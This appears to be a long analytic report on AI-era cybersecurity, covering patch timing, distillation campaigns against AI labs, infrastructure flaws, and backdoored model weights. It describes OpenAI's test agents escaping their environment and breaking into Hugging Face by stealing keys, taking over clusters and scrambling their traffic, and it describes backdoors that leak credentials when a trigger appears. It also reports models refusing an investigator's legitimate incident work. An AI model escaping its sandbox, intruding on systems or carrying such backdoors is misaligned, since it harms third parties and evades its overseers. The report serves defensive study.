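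Installing a change safely can take much longer than writing it. Prinos and Brush explain that Microsoft advises customers to spend 30 days watching what a new Defender rule would have blocked before letting it block anything, because the rule might stop software that the business depends on. The agents that defended the 6-machine network finished their changes in 3 to 15 minutes. They didn't need to be as cautious because nobody was using the network for work.

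### Organisations that patch slowly

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that, largely because of this delay, many organisations will lose even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally. Finding flaws and writing patches faster helps a company only if it installs the patches. The invented example below starts on the day both sides learn of a flaw. In it, AI makes the attacker and the software's maker ten times faster but does not change how long a customer takes to install the fix.

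| | Before AI, slow customer | With AI, slow customer | With AI, fast customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker finishes the fix | Day 10 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| The customer installs it | Day 30 | Day 21 | Day 2 |
| The attack is ready | Day 40 | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| Days exposed | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The slow customer gets the fix nine days sooner than before, and its own delay is still 20 days. It now loses because an attacker no longer needs that long.

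The second part of the argument is that AI makes attacks cheaper, so more companies become worth attacking. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they have ignored many weak companies that weren't worth the effort. If an attack costs $10,000 in labour and brings in $5,000 on average, nobody launches it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same company becomes a profitable target. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* gives some support for the lower cost. Publicly available models solved each of its hacking exercises in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. Such exercises are easier than attacking real companies, though, and RAND notes that they leave out the help AI may give defenders.

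Many companies would start with weak defenses. The British government survey cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also found that only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year. Companies tend to raise their security spending only after an attack, which may have been a sensible risk when attacks were expensive.

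The argument applies only in part to the leading AI laboratories. They can afford large security teams and early fixes, and their weights were already valuable enough to attract states, so cheaper attacks have less effect on whether anyone will try. But money does not guarantee good security. Attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and an American government review partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture. A laboratory could also guard its stored weights well but be slow to patch the research network next to them.

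Start-ups fit the argument better. A company with 20 employees may have nobody whose main job is security, and may hold a valuable model or its customers' passwords. But it has less ageing software than an old firm of the same size, and if it rents its machines from a large cloud company, that company patches part of the system. It still has to patch its own code and control who can log in.

For hosts of open models, tampering is a greater worry than weight theft. An intruder could replace a model file with one containing a backdoor, which would then reach everyone who downloads it. A host may also hold customers' private data and a lot of computing power. Large hosts can employ the staff to patch quickly. The most exposed organisations are probably those that run an open model on their own servers as a minor part of their business, such as the hospital in an earlier example. That is because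 they have to maintain the software around the model themselves.

### Who has access to the best models

Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because both can use the same tools and the balance depends partly on choices about research funding, standards for deploying AI, and who may use which model. They add that a defender such as a power company can't easily adopt an AI security tool without a standard way to check that it is reliable, whereas an attacker can use one that often fails. Records of real attacks can't settle the question either, because a rise in reported attacks might come from AI, better detection or something else.

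Developers can help defenders by giving them a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The 30-minute head start in the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues is a small version of this policy, and they consider it critical to defending the two organisations. The benefit depends on how long attackers wait for a comparable model. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Its later tests found a smaller gap, though it warns that open models may not match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

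A six-month lead would be plenty for a company that patches in days. It is less useful for shared software, where most of the flaws Project Glasswing found were still unfixed after five months. If attackers get a similar model before the fixes are in place, they can find many of the same flaws. Organisations that were already good at patching therefore benefit most from early access.

Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw in a program and prove that it can be exploited looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. If a model refuses both, the owner loses a way to test the program, while the attacker can switch to an open model, as Bengio and colleagues note. Until recently, open models were a poor substitute. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* observes that automated break-ins used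 to require the best closed models, but cites newer research in which small models achieve competitive results.

Refusals are still useful if closed models are months ahead, because they deny attackers that lead. Some developers try to keep this benefit and reduce the harm to defenders by offering their strongest security tools only to organisations they have vetted. This works well for a bank or a large AI laboratory, which can prove who it is and what it owns. A volunteer who maintains widely used software, or a three-person start-up, may find it harder to qualify and has fewer other defences.

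## Copying campaigns observed by AI companies and governments

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its reply, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that open accounts in bulk. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

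Other American developers had similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that a single campaign sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and that OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying.

By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had named seven Chinese companies. Alibaba had over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, more than nine times February's total for all three companies. Moonshot had over 23 million in the same months, and DeepSeek had 12.1 million in two weeks of July. Anthropic counted 3.4 million from Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, and 400,000 from Xiaomi. It gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax, which it accused of obtaining other people's conversations with Claude.

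Not all of the traffic counted in these totals became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as coming from their own models. Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. An agent can also need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task, so the number of separate examples must be lower than the number of exchanges. Some of the growth since February may come from better detection.

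The American government made its own accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

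On 30 September OpenAI followed with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt to extract its models' *protected reasoning*, the working that a model produces on its way to an answer and that OpenAI hides from customers. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted a pattern of extraction on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI traced related activity to over 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July. It attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but didn't know whether everyone involved was working for the same organisation.

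OpenAI published a longer account of its defences on 20 November. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that by then the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, after a sharp rise over the summer.

### Why single accounts look ordinary

A host can learn little from one customer because each account carries so little of the traffic. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, over a period Anthropic didn't give. A daily average can be calculated for the other campaigns.

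| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot's relayed customers | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Under 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Zhipu's data cleaning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

The first three rows are well within the range of an ordinary customer. The query detector that Liu, Guo and Dong tested examined batches of 1,500 requests, and an average Moonshot account would have taken about nine months to send that many. Even the last two rows could fit a business that runs an automated agent all day. But these are averages, and a few busy accounts may have sent much of the traffic. The Zhipu figure also assumes that its 273 accounts did all the cleaning.

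The content of the requests may not help identify copying either, because Moonshot's relayed requests came from customers with real problems. In the earlier benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the same detector missed every batch from a copier that took most of its questions from genuine conversations.

A copier that never contacts the host is harder still to stop. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors, which had got them from services that resell access to Claude and record the conversations. It also says MiniMax ran such a service itself through a shell company. The users may have been honest and unaware that anyone was keeping their conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that this trade is harder to catch. A host can still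 act against a reseller if it can identify the reseller's accounts.

### Finding and blocking the accounts

Hosts therefore look for what suspicious accounts have in common. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. A prompt asking for careful data analysis is harmless on its own, but it becomes harmful when hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such patterns. It blocks the requests and bans the accounts when it is confident they belong to a copying campaign.

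Banning accounts one at a time achieves little because resellers replace them. One network in the February report ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Even a large ban may not stop a copier for long. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so it can remove them all at once.

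Account checks make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity if they seem to be reselling access or working from a country it doesn't serve. It has also tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which resellers had often exploited. The American agencies advise hosts to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than one person could use them.

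A network banned by one host can still open accounts with another, so hosts share *indicators*, such as the internet addresses a network uses. Anthropic says other companies' observations helped it confirm who was behind some of the February campaigns. OpenAI passed its July findings to government channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agencies want cloud providers and resellers of several companies' models to share information too, because a copier that spreads its requests over many services may not stand out on any one of them.

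These measures also affect honest customers, and readers can't tell from a count of banned accounts how many the host banned by mistake. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) acknowledges that avoiding such mistakes is difficult because developers permit distillation for some purposes, such as adapting a model to work in the life sciences.

### Altered answers and hidden reasoning

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. In Jiang's experiment, though, deliberate errors hurt customers more than the copier. Altering answers only for suspects would spare most customers, but anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies say that Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect in order to detect such countermeasures.

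There is more evidence for hiding the reasoning. Of Jiang's nine defences, only removing the reasoning had a large effect on the student model, although this result was hard to interpret. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning. The full version stays encrypted, and the model can use it later in the same conversation.

That creates another risk, since a copier may try to recover the reasoning by reusing it elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted reuse. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its programming interface from changing the material before the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models tie the reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discard it if someone changes an earlier message. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, adds that older OpenAI models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning.

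Hiding an agent's reasoning makes the agent harder to monitor. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise long automated tasks. He says it isn't always reliable but often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A summary may preserve some of that warning, but if it leaves out the step where the agent began to ignore its orders, the customer may not notice until the agent has deleted something.

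Hiding a model's reasoning also does not prevent some uses of the model. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments, and Zhipu used it to grade other models' answers. A grade can be a single number, and it is useful for training even if the copier does not know how Claude arrived at it.

### How much harder copying became

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how well the company's new protections withstood automated attackers that adapted their attempts. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. According to Asianet Newsable, success at recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

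An average success rate is more informative here than it was for prompt injection, where one success may be enough for a thief. A copier needs thousands of examples, so the rate largely determines how many requests they must make. Assuming that both kinds of reasoning are equally useful, a copier would have chosen the 54.0% route before the change and the 0.9% route after it. Collecting 100,000 examples would have taken about 185,000 requests before the change and would take about 11 million now, 60 times as many. At the 30,000 requests a day that Moonshot's accounts relayed, the time needed would rise from about six days to about a year. The additional failed attempts would also give OpenAI many more chances to notice the copying.

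The true increase may be smaller. The published rates are averages over six attacking models, and a copier would use whichever method worked best. In one case Anthropic describes, a company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign. OpenAI's attackers could adapt too, which makes its test better than one that uses a fixed list of attacks, but OpenAI chose the attackers and ran the test itself. The comparison also changes the model and the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards would protect an older model.

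Anthropic has claimed a comparable improvement on live traffic. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the company said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data copiers collected by 90% to 99%. It also said the reasoning extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, which is the same range. Anthropic often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start.

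Unlike OpenAI's test, a fall in live traffic reflects what real copiers did. But Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the figure would also fall if copiers had learned to hide better. It would fall, too, if they had switched to another company's model.

### Did the copiers go elsewhere?

IBTimes UK, citing a report by The Information, wrote that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, the upgraded V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, after Anthropic tightened its defences. The sources were anonymous, and nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm the story. Neither OpenAI nor the two Chinese companies had confirmed it when IBTimes UK wrote.

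Zhipu's case is better documented. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It says Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic benefits from presenting its own defences as the strongest, but it also names one of its older models among the easier targets.

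Moonshot was apparently using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in July, when OpenAI saw a campaign against its own models and Anthropic was still counting Moonshot's traffic. Neither company's account shows that the copiers just moved from one company to another. The agencies' lists also include models from Google and xAI.

When a company drives a copier to a competitor, the company benefits, but the industry as a whole may gain little, since a copier who needs only one good model to learn from can use the least protected one. OpenAI's November changes closed part of the gap with Anthropic, but *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OpenAI had not yet extended its September protections to models that partner companies host. The easiest way to copy a leading model may therefore be through a partner or an older version.

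### Can outsiders check the accusations?

Most of these figures come from the companies that say their models were copied. Only they have the logs, and they have commercial and political reasons to present the threat as large. Anthropic, for example, argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. But admitting that competitors made 151 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts also makes a company's security look weak.

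The totals could also be too low because they omit copying that nobody detected, and an outside buyer of old conversations may never appear in the host's records. The reports are therefore better evidence that large campaigns took place than of how many there were.

It is harder to identify who is copying a model than to detect the copying. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attribution and that data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence if outsiders could see it. In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. OpenAI later found that people associated with Moonshot had tried to extract reasoning. This doesn't directly disprove Moonshot's denial, because the finding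 doesn't establish that the attempts succeeded or that the results went into Kimi K3.

The government advisory is weaker as an independent check because it contains a mistake in its dates. It says DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The advisory itself dates R1's release to early 2025. The agencies may have combined the original campaign with later copying, perhaps for later versions. That would not undermine the general accusation, but the list is not reliable evidence of which American models were used to train which DeepSeek models.

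The advisory's list for Moonshot has problems too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to download. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but the only attempt to copy Fable described in Anthropic's September report was Zhipu's. The agencies may have had other evidence, but they don't give it.

Better independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers' publications. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4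 to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers confirm that the practice is common and open, but not the fraudulent accounts or the millions of requests.

Independent researchers have also confirmed the technical weakness behind the July campaign. According to Tom's Hardware, they recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July and reported it to all three companies. The same attacks no longer worked once the companies had acknowledged the report. The attackers targeting OpenAI were trying related methods that same month, which is another example of attackers and researchers finding similar flaws.

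### Theft or standard practice?

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an attack. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) described the campaigns as breaches of the companies' terms of service. Reuters notes that distillation isn't illegal. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, Chinese regulators defended distillation to their American counterparts in July as a standard technique. The official said the regulators were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. That same month, the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over covert, industrial-scale copying, and China has since warned of countermeasures if America tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

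American companies learn from competitors' models too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation through closed interfaces as a long-standing grey area and points out that Elon Musk's xAI has distilled from OpenAI. Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese models with published weights, though publishing a model's weights gives others much more licence to use it than selling its answers does. This is a good argument against treating all distillation as theft, but a weaker defence of using stolen payment cards and false identities, which is wrong whatever the buyer does with the answers.

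### What the copiers gain

OpenAI's November post describes an experiment on the value of hidden reasoning. The company trained copies of one student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. It gave some students what a customer sees, including answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, and gave others the exact reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that students trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After a second round, in which models learn by trial and reward, they stayed ahead only with the most computation tested. With less, the students trained on summaries did better.

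This supports hiding the reasoning less strongly than OpenAI's emphasis on it suggests. A copier with enough computing power can apparently make up much of the difference with further training of its own. The experiment also compares two ways of copying, so it doesn't measure how much either student model gained over a model that copied nothing. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its September report gives no figures.

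Copying can save money. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from others. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that copying is attractive because a company can keep a good answer to an expensive question and train on it many times. But training a model on those answers still takes chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington research centre, lists distillation as one of three ways Chinese developers try to catch up, alongside industrial espionage and getting more computing power through smuggling, foreign data centres or Chinese-made chips.

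It is uncertain how much of China's progress comes from copying. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. The US official who spoke to Reuters said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered just as much. China also has plenty of talent, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees there.

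A steady lag could result from either copying or independent research. A copier can't learn from a model before its release, and then needs time to collect answers, train and test, so copying would produce a lag of some months. Independent researchers with fewer chips might be about as far behind. The new defences may eventually make it possible to tell which explanation is right. If copying is the main cause, the lag should grow as the defences reduce the supply of answers, provided that copiers can't get the same answers from another American company.

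## Reported breaches of the infrastructure that AI runs on

An attacker who breaks into the machines running a model can steal its weights, replace them with altered ones or lock the owner out, whereas one who copies the model through its interface gets only its answers. Most of what outsiders know about such break-ins comes from the victims or from the makers of flawed software.

### The layers under a model

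A large model runs on many graphics chips, which programs access through driver software. *Cluster software* divides the work among machines, and *serving software* takes customers' requests and returns the model's answers. Engineers build this software from packages of code that other people wrote, which they download from public repositories along with many models and datasets. Many companies also rent their machines from a cloud provider, and anyone who holds the right digital key can start those machines and read or delete their files.

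In May 2025 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in the Nvidia software that connects graphics chips to *containers*, the walled-off environments that let cloud companies run several customers' programs on one machine. Part of that software had full control of the machine but accepted settings from a customer's container, so a customer could take over the machine with a three-line file and reach other customers' models. Nvidia released a fix in July. Wiz also reported flaws that May in Triton, Nvidia's program for running AI models. A Triton error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, which an attacker could use to get into that area and eventually control the server. Nvidia fixed those flaws in August. Wiz's findings don't show whether any criminal had used these flaws.

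Coding tools have similar bugs. Check Point Research found that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, trusted configuration files that came with a project. Anyone who could add a file to a shared project could run commands on the computer of every developer who opened the project with Codex. An attacker could even get a harmless file approved and replace its contents later, because Codex didn't ask for approval again. The result resembles a prompt injection, but the attack didn't require misleading the model, so OpenAI could fix the flaw properly. TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations* reports that it did so in version 0.23.0.

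Companies often keep local copies of code packages, using programs such as JFrog's Artifactory, so that their machines don't have to contact the public internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), AI agents in one of the company's tests discovered in late June 2026 that Artifactory would accept a forged administrator credential and return a genuine one. OpenAI recognised the break-in on 5 July, nine days after it began, and told JFrog the next day. JFrog had released a new version of Artifactory by 28 July. Willison (2026) observed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the new version's release notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws.

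Agents used another Artifactory flaw to store their own software under the name of a trusted package. Any machine that requested that package could have received and run the agents' software instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

Attackers can also exploit trust in a well-known name instead of a software flaw. In May 2026 someone published a repository that looked like OpenAI's on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that the repository topped the site's trending list and spread a program that steals information from users' computers. Scanning the repository wouldn't have revealed the program, because the file there downloaded it from elsewhere only when a user ran the file. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it.

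CipherWatch reported in its headline that 244,000 users were affected. If that number comes from a download counter, it is probably too high, since programs make many downloads and some people never run what they download. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* suggests that hosts stop accounts from publishing under the names of well-known companies they have no connection to. This would be easy to do and would prevent this kind of impersonation, but it wouldn't stop malicious files published under unfamiliar names.

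Some attackers want to block an owner's access to a model rather than copy it. Fortune (2026) reports that in July the security company Sysdig found ransomware aimed at trained models on company networks. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Models make good targets because they are expensive to train and the owner may have no spare copy. Defenders can cheaply guard against this by keeping a copy that the network can't reach, though that doesn't protect the model from theft.

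### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for help with the test. Both companies published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' records, so the evidence covers both the attacker's side and the victim's, which is rare.

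*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, from the first preparations on 9 July to the last attempts on 13 July. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the consultancy noze's reading of the company's account, 7,677 of these actions took place on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average. Most of the 17,600 actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

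On 10 July one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens, which work like passwords, exposed in a public dataset. It posted them where the other agents could use them. The next day an agent published a dataset designed to exploit the software Hugging Face uses to process uploads. The dataset's settings pointed to files on the machine running that software. Hugging Face restricted which web addresses a dataset could point to but had overlooked local files, so the agents obtained secret keys stored on the machine. A second flaw then let them run commands there.

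| Weakness | What the agents gained | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Users had left access tokens in public | Accounts they could publish from | Revoke the tokens |
| The dataset software would open local files | Keys stored on the machine | Limit which files it opens |
| The dataset software ran commands hidden in a dataset's settings | Control of 41 *workers*, the programs that process datasets | Never run settings as code |
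| Workers could ask the cloud provider's internal service for keys | The identity of the machine they ran on | Block access to that service |
| A shared account had administrator's rights by mistake | Control of a cluster | Remove the rights |
| A working key to the company's private network lay within reach | A route to 181 internal devices | Use keys that expire quickly |

The agents had high-level access to several clusters less than 13 hours after first running a command on one worker. noze says the shared account gave access to several clusters and considers it the worst mistake. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one cluster and a powerful foothold in another.

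All six weaknesses are ordinary ones that the owner can repair. Hugging Face accepts that a capable human could have found and used the same flaws, according to its timeline quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attacker used existing methods at a new speed. In the earlier worked example, Hugging Face belongs in the column where the defender can fix everything but hasn't yet spent enough to do it. By 16 July it had closed the flaws in its dataset software, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing its keys.

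The agents copied four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents also opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking exercises, and affected no other public models, datasets or packages. But they had gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, which they used to submit a draft change that nobody merged. The company then checked its published packages against their expected fingerprints and found no tampering.

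The damage was limited partly because of what the agents were trying to do. A criminal with the same permissions could have tried to slip malicious code into software that thousands of other companies download. Hugging Face might have caught the change in review, but the incident doesn't show whether it would have.

#### Noticing the attack

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts connected the signals and exposed the intrusion. On noze's reading of the later timeline, however, several security tools had raised signals during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or put them together while it was happening. The two accounts could both be right if the AI system connected the signals late. About two-thirds of the agents' actions fell on 11 and 12 July, a weekend, and Hugging Face cut off their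 access on the Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

This incident tested Bejtlich's argument that an intruder has to stay hidden at every step. The agents left thousands of traces, but the defender caught them only after they had opened the files they were looking for. The thousands of failed actions also made the few successful ones somewhat harder to spot.

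Someone stealing a leading model's weights would have to hide a larger transfer. The largest single file that OpenAI describes the agents downloading was 731 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would be nearly 1,400 times as large. Hugging Face's alerts might have worked sooner against a transfer of that size, but the thief might have avoided them by spreading it over weeks.

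OpenAI took longer to notice what its own agents were doing. One of its monitoring tools raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down the compromised Artifactory system, but it resumed hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among the signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Its investigators had found some stolen Hugging Face keys, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

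#### Reconstructing it with AI

Hugging Face then had to work out which of more than 17,000 recorded events mattered. It used AI agents to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen keys and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. The attackers had also scrambled much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that the team recovered after working out the scrambling method.

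Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen keys from leaving the company. The attackers faced no such obstacle, because OpenAI had turned off some of its models' safeguards for the test. This is the clearest real example so far of restrictions hindering a defender, although Hugging Face says it isn't an argument against having them. It advises choosing and testing a model for such work before an attack.

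Wijk and colleagues estimate that their inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They were studying how the agents reasoned and cooperated, so most victims wouldn't need to spend as much, but the figure gives some idea of how expensive it can be to understand an attack on this scale.

The agents left more than 500 files in public repositories, so outsiders can check part of the account. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on those files. But the finding that the agents touched nothing else depends on Hugging Face's own review, and noze points out that no independent forensic team had confirmed it.

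This record is more useful than most breach reports because it includes many failed actions, while most victims see only part of what the intruder tried. But it still describes a successful breach. To estimate how often such campaigns succeed, researchers would also need reports from companies that the same agents probed but couldn't enter, and those companies may never notice the attempt.

### Code and backdoors in model files

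A downloaded model file may contain a program that attacks the computer when someone opens it, or the model's weights may contain a backdoor.

The first problem comes largely from Pickle, a format that Python programmers use to save data. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can run any program the file's author chooses. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, researchers at F5 Labs warn that attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files this way, and that a repository's scans don't guarantee safety. But model weights are only numbers, so developers can share them in a format such as safetensors, which has no place for instructions. A company can close this route by loading only such formats and refusing to run the separate scripts that come with some models.

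Changing a model's file format doesn't remove a backdoor in its weights. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. Doing so required only a public dataset and a rented graphics chip, Help Net Security reports. When the altered model ran as a coding agent in Codex CLI and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. ProjectDiscovery thinks that almost none of the tools companies now use would detect the backdoor.

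Other demonstrations suggest that planting a backdoor in an open model takes little skill or money. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a small model that answers normally until it reads "summarize today's meetings", then tries to collect the user's credentials and send them to an outside address. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same backdoor in five open models with a single small round of training each. AISLE also discusses triggers based on a general idea instead of a fixed phrase. These are harder to train because the model may learn the wrong cue, but they leave defenders with no particular string to search for.

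All three companies altered the models themselves, so their results don't measure how many backdoored models are in circulation. An attacker also has to persuade people to download the altered copy, though the fake OpenAI repository suggests this is possible. A company can block the theft of passwords by letting its agent reach only approved addresses, and could block Hu and colleagues' hostile command the same way.

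### A backdoor in a model's memory

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, hid a backdoor in a part of the model that a careful inspector might overlook. Some recent models keep part of what they have learned in large tables. For each short run of words in the prompt, the model looks up an entry in a table and adds a signal based on it to the calculation it is carrying out. Leaving out some details, the added signal is

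α × W × e

where e is the entry, W is a grid of learned numbers that converts it into a usable form, and α is a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the entry counts. The model calculates α afresh each time from the entry and the surrounding text. An attacker can change the entries, the conversion or the numbers behind the gate, and leave the main network exactly as it was.

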